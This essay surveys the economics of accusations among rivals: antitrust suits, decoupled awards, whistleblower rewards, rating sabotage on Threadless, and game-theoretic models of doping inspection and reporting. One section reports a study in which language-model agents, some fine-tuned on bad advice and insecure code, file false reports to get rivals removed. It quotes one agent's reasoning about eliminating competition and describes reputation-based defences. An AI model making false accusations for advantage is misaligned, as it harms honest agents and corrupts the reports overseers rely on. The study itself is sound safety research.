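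McAfee and colleagues conclude that letting competitors sue always helps society if courts are accurate enough to produce the outcome in the first row. With less accurate courts, it helps only if the government is inefficient at bringing cases, so that the benefit of the violations competitors deter outweighs the harm from their false suits. Their model leaves out some violations that competitors are unlikely to report. A firm outside a price-fixing cartel may benefit from the cartel's high prices, and a firm that an illegal scheme has driven out of business may no longer exist to sue.

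### Paying the accuser less than the accused pays

Large damages, such as treble damages, deter violations but also make false suits more attractive. In the example, trebling raises the award to 300. A false suit then brings in 30 on average, twice what it costs, even if the court is right 90% of the time.

The two effects can be separated if the plaintiff does not receive everything the defendant pays. McAfee and colleagues call this decoupling and trace the idea to Schwartz (1980). Suppose the court is right 80% of the time and a firm found guilty pays 300, with 50 going to the plaintiff and the rest to the public. A suit over a real violation then brings the plaintiff 40 on average, and a false suit brings 10. Since suing costs 15, the second firm sues only over real violations. The first firm can make improvements without fear of a suit, and a violation would cost it far more than it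 could gain.

Any award between about 19 and 75 would have worked. With a lower award, the second firm would not sue over real violations, and a higher one would make false suits profitable. The range widens as the court becomes more accurate, because the highest workable award is r/(1 − r) times the lowest, where r is the probability that the court is right. This ratio is 4 when the court is right 80% of the time, but only 1.5 when it is right 60% of the time. If the court is right only half the time, no award can encourage true suits without also encouraging false ones. Decoupling therefore needs a fairly accurate court, because with a poor one the legislature would have to estimate the firms' costs very precisely.

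The government could also charge competitors a fee to have it sue. A free complaint is cheap talk, but a firm's willingness to pay reveals something about what it knows. With r at 80%, a competitor expects to gain 80 from a public suit if its rival broke the law and 20 if it did not, so a fee of 50 would attract only true complaints. McAfee and colleagues found that this works only if competitors cannot sue on their own and the government cannot sue unless someone has paid. Otherwise competitors may keep their money and wait for the government to sue anyway. Decoupling doesn't require a ban on either kind of suit, but unlike the fee, it requires knowing both firms' legal costs to set the award.

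Both solutions assume that the accuser gains only if it wins. A takeover target that sues to gain time gets what it wants as soon as the case begins, so reducing its award would not stop it. A fee would stop it only if the fee exceeded the value of the delay, and a fee that high might also discourage firms with true complaints. Decoupling works best against accusers who want the damages.

Legal scholars disagree about how much weight to give the danger of false suits. In *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, Lancieri (2026) examines all 474 of the Supreme Court's antitrust decisions over 130 years and argues that American competition policy cannot recover without private litigation. The model is compatible with that view if courts are accurate, but it does not estimate how accurate they are.

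### Rewards for information

Governments also pay for tips, which can tempt people to make false reports. Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, models a government that can find violations by hiring investigators or by paying whistleblowers. Reporting harms the whistleblower, for example by damaging their career, so the reward has to be large enough to compensate them. But a larger reward may also encourage false reports. Givati finds that rewards are better than investigators when the risk of false reports is small.

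In Givati's model, the government's best reward may rise or fall as the risk of a false report grows. *Of snitches and riches* (2018), a later article on American tax and securities rewards, likewise finds that a greater chance of a successful false report may call for a larger reward.

A simple example, not Givati's own, shows how this can happen. Suppose the personal cost of reporting is spread evenly between 0 and 100 across potential whistleblowers, and the authority pays 50 for every report it upholds. It upholds 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones. A witness to a violation expects 45 from reporting it, so 45% of witnesses do. Someone who has seen nothing expects 5 from inventing a violation, so 5% do. A guilty person then has a 40.5% chance of punishment and an innocent person 0.5%, which gives people a good reason to obey the law.

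Now suppose the authority upholds half of all false reports. With the same reward, 25% of people who have seen nothing make a false report, and an innocent person's chance of punishment rises to 12.5%. The gap between a guilty person's chance of punishment and an innocent person's shrinks from 40 percentage points to 28. To restore the 40-point gap, the authority would have to raise the reward to about 71. More real witnesses would then come forward, but the share of people who have seen nothing and report anyway would rise to 36%. Once the reward passes about 111, every real witness already reports, so any further increase attracts only false reports.

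A larger reward can therefore strengthen deterrence without making reports more believable. People are nine times as likely to report a guilty person as an innocent one in the first case, but only 1.8 times as likely in the second, and raising the reward to 71 does not change the second ratio. To make reports more believable, an authority has to check them more accurately.

False reports have not been a major problem in several American reward programmes, according to *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017). This is less reassuring about competitors than about whistleblowers in general, because an employee who reports an employer usually has little to gain except the reward, while a competitor also gains from the damage to the accused.

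### Undercounting a rival's work

Lawsuits and tip-offs are poor tests of these models because outsiders rarely learn which accusations were false. Researchers have had more success studying competitors who assess each other's work, because they can compare the assessments competitors give when they have something to gain with those they give when they don't.

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment on whether rivals mark each other down falsely. Participants performed a real task, either for a piece rate or in a tournament with a prize. In some sessions they also counted each other's output and rated its quality, so tournament participants could cheat a rival out of the prize by marking down the rival's work. Under piece rates nobody gained by lowering a colleague's count, so those sessions show how harshly people judge each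 other without a prize at stake.

Participants undermined each other more in the tournament. The prize increased effort only when they had no say over each other's results. There is less point in working hard if a rival can undercount the work. An independent auditor also rated the quality of the output. Carpenter and colleagues report in their 2007 working paper that work tended to be more careless in the tournament, so adjusting for quality reduces the tournament's benefit further.

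The comparison with piece rates is the experiment's main strength, since it shows that participants weren't simply careless or harsh. But they had little to lose by lying. An employee who repeatedly undercounts the same colleague's work risks becoming known for it, and might have to keep working with the victim. The experiment is probably closest to anonymous peer review, or to a workplace where managers never check what employees say about one another.

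### Ratings among T-shirt designers

The best field evidence comes from Threadless, a company that runs weekly T-shirt design contests. Community members rate each submitted design from zero to five stars over a week. The company then picks the winners, typically three to six a week, from the highest-rated designs. It never reveals who gave which rating, so designers can secretly mark down their competitors.

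Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed ten years of company data, including 38 million ratings that about 75,000 designers gave to 154,000 submissions in 511 contests. They measured sabotage as an increase in the chance that a rater gave zero stars when competing.

A zero can be an honest opinion. To separate dislike from strategy, Riedl and colleagues compared the ratings designers gave in weeks when they entered the contest with those they gave in weeks when they did not. Suppose a designer gives zero stars to 20% of designs in the weeks when she does not compete and to 25% in the weeks when she does. General harshness would not explain the increase, because it would affect her ratings equally in both. The designs might have been worse in the weeks when she competed, but designers who were not competing rated the same designs,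 and their ratings would show it. Riedl and colleagues attributed to competition only the difference that remained after accounting for each designer's habits and each design's quality.

On average, designers were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give zero stars when they were competing, which is the opposite of sabotage. Most of them also rated their own work, and 97% of those ratings were five stars, while the average rating for other people's designs was 1.8.

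The effect of competing on zero ratings varies with designers' skill, which Riedl and colleagues measured by the average rating of a designer's earlier submissions. According to their estimates, when both the rater and the target have a skill of 1, competing lowers the chance of a zero by about 4 percentage points. At the average skill of about 2.3, it makes almost no difference, and at 3 it raises the chance by about 2 points. The increase reaches about 6 points among the strongest designers, though the data contain few ratings by people that good. The target's skill has a larger effect than the rater's, as Münster's model of attacks on the strongest contestant would predict.

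Strong designers were also the more frequent saboteurs, which is more surprising because in judo and football the weaker side resorted to sabotage more. The number of competitors probably explains the difference. A judo match has two, while a Threadless contest has about 400 entries, so Konrad's dispersion effect applies. If a weak designer marks down one good design, she gains very little because many others still stand between her and the prize, but another strong designer may move into a winning place.

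Designers might still differ in some other way in the weeks when they compete. For example, they may enter when they expect the other designs to be poor. A change in the prize helps to rule this out. In 2005 Threadless doubled the prize from $500 to $1,000 and announced it on the day it took effect, so nobody could prepare. Riedl and colleagues compared the six months before the change with the six months after. Competing designers were 3.7 points less likely to give a zero than non-competing designers before the change, but only 1.5 points less likely afterwards.

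The larger prize therefore made competitors less generous, although on average still more generous than outsiders. Honest dislike is a poor explanation for the shift, because the designs had improved, and ratings from designers who were not competing rose from 1.18 to 1.39 stars. When Riedl and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened four weeks earlier, they found no such increase in zeros. This is some of the clearest evidence outside sport for Lazear's claim that a wider prize spread increases sabotage.

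Even a small amount of false marking can change who wins. When Riedl and colleagues recalculated the rankings without the estimated sabotage, the top design changed in 12% of all contests and 25% of close ones, and at least one of the top three changed in 48% of all contests. Removing designers' ratings of their own work changed the top design in only 1.4% of contests, probably because almost everyone rated themselves highly and the effects cancelled out.

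For each additional standard deviation of sabotage they received, designers in the bottom fifth for skill were also 16% less likely to enter the next contest, while those in the top fifth were 12% more likely. Münster worried that sabotage would drive away the most able contestants, but the opposite seems to have happened here. Riedl and colleagues suggest that strong designers enjoy fierce competition. However, the researchers could only estimate how much sabotage each design had received, and designers who attract a lot of it may also be the ones who think they are close to winning.

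They also propose that designers are generous to weak competitors partly to excuse their harshness towards strong ones. Competing designers did spread their ratings more widely, which is consistent with this. A simpler explanation is that designers lose nothing by being kind to a design that has no chance of winning.

Unlike an accusation, a low rating makes no factual claim that anyone could investigate or refute, and the rater is anonymous. It also harms the target less than a ban or a criminal charge would. Designers had almost nothing to lose by marking competitors down, yet most did not, which suggests that moral reluctance or loyalty to the community held them back. Firms competing for a market may feel less of either. Researchers have also used a field experiment to look for self-serving distortion in entrepreneurs' reports about their peers.

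### AI agents that report their competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied something closer to a formal accusation. They put agents built on large language models into three simulated competitions where the agents could report each other for breaking the rules. In the first, agents wrote advertisements to win the votes of simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake where overfishing could destroy the stock.

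Each report named an agent and gave a reason. In the simplest version of the system, the platform immediately removed any reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. False reports carried no penalty. Under these rules, an agent that cares only about its own reward has an accusation threshold below zero, and its best strategy is to report every competitor.

Half the agents in each simulation were "bad" by design. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure computer code, neither of which had anything to do with the competitions or with reporting. They told others to win at all costs, sometimes adding a hint or an explicit instruction to use reports to eliminate competitors. They trained some of the good agents on sound advice and secure code, and told the rest to be friendly and follow the rules.

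In one of their two methods for identifying false reports, the researchers had a separate language model judge whether each agent had broken the rules. They counted a report as false if the model had not flagged the accused agent. This model missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that a more expensive one found, so some of the "false" reports were probably true.

Second, they looked for signs of intent in the reasoning that agents wrote before acting. They used another language model to classify 896 transcripts from the advertising competition. A transcript counted as explicit abuse if the agent tied a report directly to gaining an advantage or removing a rival. One agent justified a report by writing that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A transcript counted as suspicious if the agent discussed competition around the time of the report without admitting a motive.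 This method probably underestimates abuse because it finds only the agents that wrote down their reasons.

In the advertising and chatbot competitions, reports from agents trained on bad advice and code were false much more often than reports from well-trained agents. The platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. A second model showed the same pattern, and its badly trained agents' reports were mostly false. In the fishing competition, though, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate.

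Ye and Steinhardt explain this by what the agents stood to gain. An advertiser benefits from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, while a fishing agent benefits most from the removal of one that overfishes, because overfishing depletes the stock it depends on. Selfish agents can therefore report accurately when the violation itself hurts them. But agents instructed to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishing competition too, so many that the system collapsed within three rounds.

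Increasing the number of agents from 16 to 64 made no significant difference to false reporting. The dispersion effect, in which more rivals share the benefit of an accusation, discourages an accuser only if accusing has some downside. If it has none, even a tiny share of the benefit is enough incentive. Ye and Steinhardt also consider the possibility that current models aren't sophisticated enough to adjust to the level of competition.

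They then tested four ways to make the system harder to abuse. In the first, a small language model checked each report before the platform removed anyone. The second also removed the reporter if the model rejected the report. The other two gave each agent a reputation based on its past reports, and checked an accusation only when the accusers' combined reputation was high enough. An agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, which is just enough to trigger a check. In the basic version of the reputation system, one false report lowers it to 1/2 and a second to 2/5. In the escalating version, each false report counts more heavily than the last, and with a penalty factor of 3 the same two reports lower it to 1/3 and then 1/6.

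The scores below measure how well each system removed rule-breakers while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random.

| System | Badly trained agents: ads | Chatbots | Fishing | Agents told to abuse reports: ads | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
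| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Reputation with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing false reporters worked best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, because they soon revealed themselves. Among badly trained chatbots it did worse than chance. Good agents sometimes made mistakes, as did the small model that checked their reports, and a single failed report was enough to remove one. McAfee and colleagues' point about courts also applies here, since how well a severe penalty for false accusations works depends on how accurately those accusations are identified.

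The escalating reputation system was more reliable. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of competition and agent type that Ye and Steinhardt tested, including six that the table leaves out. When an agent made a false report, the system gave less weight to its later reports instead of removing it, so an honest agent could stay in after a mistake.

These scores measure the accuracy of removals, so they do not show that agents made fewer false reports. Ye and Steinhardt describe the penalties as a deterrent, but the agents received no direct feedback on whether their reports passed the check. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from ignoring or removing false reporters. The simulations also cannot show how common false reporting would be among ordinary AI agents, because the researchers deliberately made half of the agents bad.

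## The doping game in which losers report winners

In McAfee and colleagues' model of antitrust suits, a firm finds out for certain whether its competitor broke the law. Most rivals can't be certain. A sprinter who finishes second doesn't see what the winner took, and a company that loses a public contract doesn't see whether the winner bribed an official. *On Cheating and Whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, 2004) describes how such a rival can still know more than the authority does. An athlete who doped and still lost has more reason to suspect the winner of doping than a clean athlete who lost would have.

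*On cheating, doping and whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Bruegger and Loertscher, 2008) compares two games. In the inspection game, the controller decides on its own whether to test the winner, while in the reporting game it asks the loser first. The paper claims that asking the loser reduces cheating, makes testing cheaper and, if punishments are heavy enough, leaves everyone involved better off. An earlier version from 2003 had already set out both games and claimed the same advantages.

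### Why everyone randomizes

Two athletes compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. Each decides in secret whether to dope. Suppose for now that they are equally talented. If both dope or both stay clean, each wins half the time. If only one dopes, that athlete always wins.

The controller sees who won and can test the winner. As before, a test costs the controller k and catching a cheat is worth 1. The test is always accurate, so a doped winner who is tested loses the prize and suffers a further punishment, P. If P is 0, the cheat is only disqualified, and if P is 5, the cheat also receives a ban that hurts as much as losing five more prizes.

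Without tests, both athletes dope, because doping raises an athlete's chance of winning from 50% to 100% against a clean opponent and from 0% to 50% against a doped one. According to Buechel and colleagues, game theorists have often modelled doping as this kind of prisoner's dilemma since Breivik's work in 1992.

But if every winner is doped, the controller should test them all, and then nobody would dope. As with the fare dodgers, the only stable outcome is for athletes to dope some of the time and the controller to test some of the time.

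The controller's payoffs determine how often athletes dope. Let α be the probability that an athlete dopes. The winner is clean only if both athletes are, which has probability (1 − α)². The controller is willing to test some winners and not others only if the probability that a winner is doped exactly equals the cost of a test:

1 − (1 − α)² = k, so α = 1 − √(1 − k).

If k is 0.4, α is about 22.5%. With any less doping, tests would cost more than they brought in and the controller would stop testing. With any more, it would test every winner.

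The athletes' payoffs in turn determine how often the controller tests. When opponents dope 22.5% of the time, a clean athlete wins 38.7% of contests and a doped one wins 88.7%. Each doped win, though, carries a probability t of a test that costs the athlete 1 + P. Doping and staying clean are equally attractive when

t = 1 / ((1 + P)(2 − α)).

With P at 5, the controller tests about 9.4% of winners.

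### Why a heavier punishment does not reduce doping

The penalty P appears in the formula for testing but not in the one for doping. If the authority lengthens its bans, athletes dope less at first, so too few tests come back positive to cover their cost. The controller then tests less, which makes doping attractive again, and the doping rate returns to 22.5%. Raising P from 5 to 10 therefore reduces testing from 9.4% of winners to 5.1% but leaves doping unchanged. Lowering the cost of a test, k, from 0.4 to 0.2 does reduce doping, to 10.6%.

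This result requires a punishment that is worth nothing to the controller, such as a ban. If the controller keeps the fine, as in the fare-dodging example, doubling it from 60 to 120 would halve the share of passengers who dodge, because inspections would pay for themselves with half as many dodgers.

The controller must also be unable to commit to testing in advance. If all other athletes are clean and P is 5, testing one winner in twelve (8.3%) is enough to keep an athlete clean, which is less testing than the controller does in the inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that an inspector with a limited number of visits can induce legal behaviour as long as inspections remain, if the inspector can commit to a random schedule.

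Berentsen and colleagues rule out such a commitment because the controller would have to keep paying for tests that everyone expects to be negative. They think enough money could end doping, but that the spending would be hard to justify once everybody was clean. In earlier work, Berentsen proposed punishments that depend on an athlete's ranking, which would prevent doping with fewer tests than under the International Olympic Committee's rules.

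People seem to respond to punishment more than the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, ran a version of the inspection game with 196 participants. Half could steal money from each other, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and a caught thief lost 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In theory, the heavier punishment should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Inspections fell by less than that, and theft also fell.

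Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that people learn only slowly in such games. In a later experiment with 200 participants, reported in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) found that giving inspectors a stronger incentive reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspections, contrary to the theory. In practice, heavier punishments probably deter some doping even if nobody reports anyone, so comparing the reporting game with the inspection game somewhat favors the reporting game.

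### What a doped loser knows

The reporting game adds one step, in which the controller asks the loser about the winner after the contest. The loser answers either "the winner is doped" or "I don't know", and the controller then decides whether to test. The controller pays the confirmation reward, R, and collects the refutation penalty, F. A loser who says "I don't know" neither pays nor receives anything.

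The loser does not inherit the prize, and reporting itself has no cost, so B and c are both zero. The accusation threshold is then F/(R + F). If R is 0.1 and F is 0.5, a loser needs to be at least 83% sure of the winner's guilt for an accusation to be worthwhile.

A doped loser is completely sure. Doping always beats a clean opponent, so anyone who beat a doped athlete must have doped too. (Berentsen and colleagues relax this assumption, and the one about perfect tests, in later parts of the paper.) A clean loser can't tell whether the winner doped or was simply luckier. That loser's belief in the winner's guilt is

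α / (α + ½(1 − α)) = 2α / (1 + α).

At the doping rate of about 17% that results in this game, a clean loser believes there is a 29% chance that the winner doped, which is far too low to make an accusation worthwhile. A doped loser sees the same result but knows that the winner also doped, because a doped player always beats a clean one.

Berentsen and colleagues look for a separating equilibrium in which only doped losers accuse and the controller tests only after an accusation. It has to satisfy four conditions:

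- A doped loser must prefer to accuse. Since the accusation is certain to be confirmed, any R above zero is enough.
- A clean loser must prefer to keep quiet. This holds because 29% is below the threshold of 83%.
- The controller must want to test after an accusation. Every accusation is true, so each test earns it 1 − k − R, or 0.5.
- The controller must not want to test after silence. Only clean losers keep quiet, so silence gives the controller the same 29% belief that they have. That is below k, which is 40%, and a test would lose money.

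The condition on silence is the hard one to meet. Berentsen and colleagues set R below 1 − k and F above k, which makes testing an accused winner profitable whether or not the accusation is true. These limits also keep a clean loser's accusation threshold above k, so if the controller is too unsure to test after silence, a clean loser is too unsure to accuse. The remaining condition is that doping must be rare enough for the controller not to test unaccused winners.

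Athletes still randomize between doping and staying clean. Against a clean opponent, doping raises the chance of winning by one half. Against a doped opponent, a clean athlete always loses and gets nothing, while a doped athlete is equally likely to win and receive the punishment or to lose and collect the reward. Gains and losses balance when

½(1 − α) = ½α(P − R), so α = 1 / (1 + P − R).

With P at 5 and R at 0.1, athletes dope 1/5.9 of the time, or about 17%.

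Berentsen and colleagues (2003) explain why the punishment now deters doping. The controller tests after every accusation, so it no longer responds to a heavier punishment by testing less. The number of tests depends instead on how often the athletes dope. When the punishment P rises, doping has to fall before an athlete is again indifferent between doping and not doping.

The reward slightly encourages doping, because only a doped loser can collect it. Raising R from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the doping rate from 17% to 18%, so the authority should keep the reward small. Changing F has no effect on doping as long as F stays above k, because nobody makes a false accusation in this equilibrium and so the penalty is never paid.

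### Why losers cannot all give the same answer

Berentsen and colleagues show that the outcome is unstable if every loser accuses the winner, and also if every loser keeps quiet.

Suppose no loser ever accused the winner. If one did, the controller would test the winner, because R and F make that test profitable whether or not the accusation is true. A doped loser would therefore accuse the winner, since doing so would earn R for certain.

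Now suppose every loser accused the winner. The controller would test every winner, so no athlete would dope. Every accusation would then be false and would cost the accuser F, so losers would do better to keep quiet.

Clean losers can't accuse only some of the time either. To do so, a clean loser would have to be at least 83% sure that the winner had doped. The controller needs to be only 40% sure to order a test, so it would test the winner even if such a loser kept quiet. The winner would then face a test whatever the loser said and would never dope, so the clean loser would have no reason to suspect the winner.

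The controller would also test some winners whom nobody had accused, but only if its belief that a silent loser's opponent had doped were exactly 40%, which requires athletes to dope 25% of the time. They would not dope that often when P is 5, because at that rate doping gains an athlete 0.375 on average against clean opponents and loses 0.61 against doped ones, even before any extra tests.

The separating equilibrium is therefore the only one. Cheap talk always allows an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, but here the refutation penalty F prevents that by covering the cost of the test when the accusation is false. If the controller could not collect F from the loser, it might reasonably ignore accusations, and a doped loser would gain nothing by making one.

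### How much doping and testing fall

The table compares the two games over 1,000 contests, with k = 0.4, P = 5, R = 0.1 and F = 0.5. The figures are rounded.

| Per 1,000 contests | Inspection game | Reporting game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither athlete dopes | 600 | 690 |
| One athlete dopes | 349 | 282 |
| Both athletes dope | 51 | 29 |
| Tests | 94 | 29 |
| Tests that find a doped winner | 38 | 29 |
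| Tests that find a clean winner | 56 | 0 |

Tests fall from 9.4% of contests to 2.9%. The controller catches about 9% of doped winners in both games, so the reduction comes mostly from no longer testing clean winners.

Losers in this game accuse 9% of doped winners and no clean ones, so an accusation proves that the winner doped. If the loser stays silent, the controller's estimate of the probability that the winner doped falls only from 31% to 29%.

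In the 282 contests where only one athlete dopes, the doped athlete wins and the clean loser does not report the winner. The controller therefore never catches these dopers, and the clean athletes whom the rules are meant to protect never get a prize back through this scheme. An athlete who dopes risks being reported only by an opponent who also doped, but that risk is enough to reduce doping.

The scheme needs a heavy punishment. At the equilibrium doping rate, the controller's belief after silence is 2/(2 + P − R), and this must not exceed k. Rearranging gives

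P ≥ R + 2(1 − k)/k,

which is 3.1 in the example. With P at only 2, athletes would dope 34% of the time. A winner whom nobody had accused would then be doped with a probability of 51%, so the controller would test after silence and the equilibrium would break down.

| Punishment (P) | Doping, inspection game | Tests, inspection game | Doping, reporting game | Tests, reporting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
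| 2 | 22.5% | 18.8% | No separating equilibrium | – |
| 3.3 | 22.5% | 13.1% | 23.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 22.5% | 9.4% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 22.5% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

With P at 3.3, asking losers to report winners reduces testing but slightly increases doping. In the inspection game, the controller starts testing everyone once more than 40% of all winners are doped. In the reporting game, it applies the same 40% threshold only to winners whom nobody has accused. Because accusations already identify the contests in which both athletes doped, the overall doping rate can reach 25% before the controller reacts. Doping falls below 22.5% only if P exceeds about 3.5.

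Cheaper tests make these conditions harder to meet. If k is 0.1, P must be at least 18.1, because otherwise the controller would keep testing winners whom nobody had accused. The controller also needs the losers' help less, since doping in the inspection game is then only about 5%. Asking losers is therefore most useful where investigations are expensive.

### When one athlete is better

Berentsen and colleagues also let one athlete be the favourite, who wins with probability σ if both athletes dope or both stay clean. Suppose σ is 0.6 and the other payoffs are unchanged.

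In the inspection game, the favourite dopes 26% of the time and the underdog 19%. If both doped equally often, a win by the underdog would be more suspicious, since an underdog is less likely to win without an unfair advantage. The controller would then want to test only winning underdogs. The controller is indifferent between testing either winner only if the favourite dopes more often.

The controller still tests the underdog more often, after 10.8% of the underdog's wins and 7.9% of the favourite's. Doping is more tempting for the underdog because it raises the chance of beating a clean opponent from 40% to 100%, compared with 60% to 100% for the favourite.

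In the inspection game, the favourite still wins 60% of the time, just as if neither athlete could dope or both always did.

In the reporting game, the favourite's doping rate falls to 24% and the underdog's to 12%, while the share of contests with a test falls from 9.1% to 2.8%. The underdog's rate falls by more, so the favourite now wins about 63% of contests.

The equilibrium requires a heavier punishment when the contest is more lopsided. The minimum P rises from 3.1 between equals to 3.9 when the favourite wins 60% of the time, 5.2 at 70% and 7.9 at 80%. A doped underdog risks an accusation only by beating a favourite who also doped, which becomes less likely as the gap in talent grows. The underdog is then deterred from doping only if the favourite dopes often, and this makes the controller suspicious of favourites even when losers keep quiet.

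Berentsen and colleagues let the controller test the two athletes at different rates but require the same punishment for both, on the principle of equality before the law. The authority therefore has to set P high enough to reduce the favourite's doping. When σ is 0.6, the underdog dopes less than in the inspection game once P exceeds about 2.9, provided that the equilibrium exists, but the favourite does so only once P exceeds about 4.4.

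### Whether everyone gains

Berentsen and colleagues show that if P is high enough to reduce both athletes' doping, both athletes and the controller are better off on average than in the inspection game. In the example with equal athletes, each athlete's expected payoff rises from 0.387 to 0.415, and the controller's rises from zero to 0.014 per contest.

The athletes gain because clean opponents become more common, and a clean athlete can win only against another clean athlete. This benefits all athletes because they are always indifferent between doping and staying clean, so they do exactly as well as they would by staying clean. The controller gains because it now makes a profit on every test. In the inspection game it only breaks even, since athletes dope just often enough for tests to cover their cost.

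"Better off" here refers to the athletes' prospects before the contest. Afterward, a doped winner whom the loser accuses would have preferred that the loser stay silent. Berentsen and colleagues argue that athletes would still have no reason to agree in advance to withhold what they know, because that would return them to the inspection game.

The claim also depends on what the reporting game is compared with. Without any testing, both athletes would dope and each would win half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5, which is higher than in either game. Doping harms nobody's health in this model and leaves the odds of winning unchanged. Berentsen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fairness therefore can't justify fighting doping in their game. The case for controls has to rest on something the model leaves out, such as the health costs of the drugs.

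### The truthful accuser has also cheated

Only losers who doped make accusations in this equilibrium, so a controller that hears an accusation knows that both athletes doped. The loser reports the winner only because the rules leave the loser's own doping unpunished. Berentsen and colleagues call this "courageous" leniency, Spagnolo's term for when the authority rewards a violator who reports instead of merely reducing the sanction.

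A small risk of punishment would be enough to stop these losers from reporting. If a doped loser who accuses the winner might receive the same punishment, then with a punishment P of 5 and a reward R of 0.1, a 2% chance of being punished cancels out the reward. The expected punishment is a reporting cost, c, and once it exceeds R, even a loser who is certain that the winner doped stays quiet. The controller must then test without the losers' reports, and doping returns to 22.5%.

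A larger reward could make up for some of this risk. But the controller loses money on a true accusation if the reward R exceeds 1 − k, or 0.6, so it would not willingly pay enough to compensate a loser for more than a 12% chance of punishment.

The risk of punishment also deters losers who doped and know that the winner did too, but not clean losers who are only guessing. An authority that listened only to accusers with clean records would hear from people who are 29% sure and shut out those who know. Trevor Graham, the compromised coach behind the BALCO tip, kept his own risk low by first calling anonymously.

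In the model, the controller earns nothing by catching a loser, so it never tests one. An amnesty for doped losers therefore costs the authority almost nothing, only R. Real anti-doping authorities also test athletes who finish behind the winner, so an amnesty would require them to give up some punishments. Athletes who expected to lose might then dope more freely.

The controller could question the winner instead. A clean winner knows the loser was clean too, since a doped loser would have won. But a doped winner who feared punishment would give the same answer as a clean one. Berentsen and colleagues consider granting winners immunity and a small reward for honest testimony. They suspect this would cost more, because the controller would have to keep paying clean winners and also test losers.

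They suggest that the same reasoning applies to rigged elections and to public contracts. A company that bribed an official and still lost the contract can be fairly sure that the winner cheated too, if bribes are as effective as doping is in the model. An honest company that lost may have made a worse offer. The authority would therefore learn more from the company that paid a bribe, but that company will come forward only if it trusts the authority not to prosecute it.

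## Where the doping result weakens

In the reporting game, a doped athlete never loses to a clean one, so a doped loser knows that the winner doped. The loser's report is also safe, because tests never err and the controller always wants to catch cheats. Conditions are rarely this favourable in sport or business.

### When doping does not guarantee a win

Berentsen and colleagues let s be the probability that a doped athlete beats an equally talented clean one. In the basic game s is 1, while at ½ the drug does nothing. Anywhere in between, a doped loser may have lost to a clean athlete who had a good day. If each athlete dopes with probability α, the losers' beliefs that the winner doped are

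doped loser: α / (α + 2(1 − α)(1 − s))

clean loser: 2sα / (2sα + 1 − α).

When s is 1, the doped loser is certain that the winner doped. As s falls towards ½, both losers' beliefs approach α, the ordinary rate of doping. At ½, the doped loser knows no more about the winner than the clean loser does.

The scheme still requires the clean loser's estimate of the probability that the winner doped to be below k, the cost of a test, because otherwise the controller would test winners whom nobody had accused. But now the doped loser's estimate must also be at least k, or a test after an accusation would not be worth its cost. Changing the reward R or the penalty F cannot remove this requirement, because both are payments between the loser and the controller. Together, they gain 1 if the winner doped and spend k on the test. If k is 0.4 and the doped loser's estimate is only 35%, they lose 0.05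 on average, so no combination of R and F can make the loser willing to accuse and the controller willing to test.

Suppose R and F are negligible, and F is two-thirds of R so that the accusation threshold equals k. Doping then raises an athlete's chance of winning by s − ½ against either kind of opponent. It costs the athlete the prize and the punishment P when both athletes doped and the athlete wins, which has probability α/2. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

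s − ½ = (α/2)(1 + P), so α = (2s − 1)/(1 + P).

When s is 0.8, the clean loser's belief stays below 40% only if athletes dope at most 29.4% of the time, which requires P to be at least 1.04. The doped loser's belief stays above 40% only if they dope at least 21.1% of the time, which requires P to be at most 1.85. The table repeats the calculation for other values of s.

| Chance that doping beats clean (s) | Punishments that work (P) | Doping, reporting game | Doping, inspection game |
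|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 or more | 25%, falling towards 0 | 22.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.96 to 5.80 | 27% to 12% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1.04 to 1.85 | 29% to 21% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 0.24 to 0.40 | 32% to 29% | 31% |

Very large punishments therefore eliminate cheating only in the first row, where doping is perfectly effective. Berentsen and colleagues limit their claim to that case, and for less effective doping they prove only that some combination of punishment, reward and penalty works. The table shows how narrow the choice can be. The punishment of 5 from the earlier examples would still work at 0.9 but is far too heavy at 0.8.

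If the punishment is too heavy, doping becomes rare, and a doped athlete who loses has probably lost to a clean one. The controller would then ignore the loser's accusation, and doping would become safe again. In one stable outcome with s at 0.8 and P at 5, athletes still dope 21% of the time, and the controller tests slightly fewer than half of the winners whom losers accuse. Raising P further would reduce the testing and leave the doping rate unchanged, exactly as in the inspection game.

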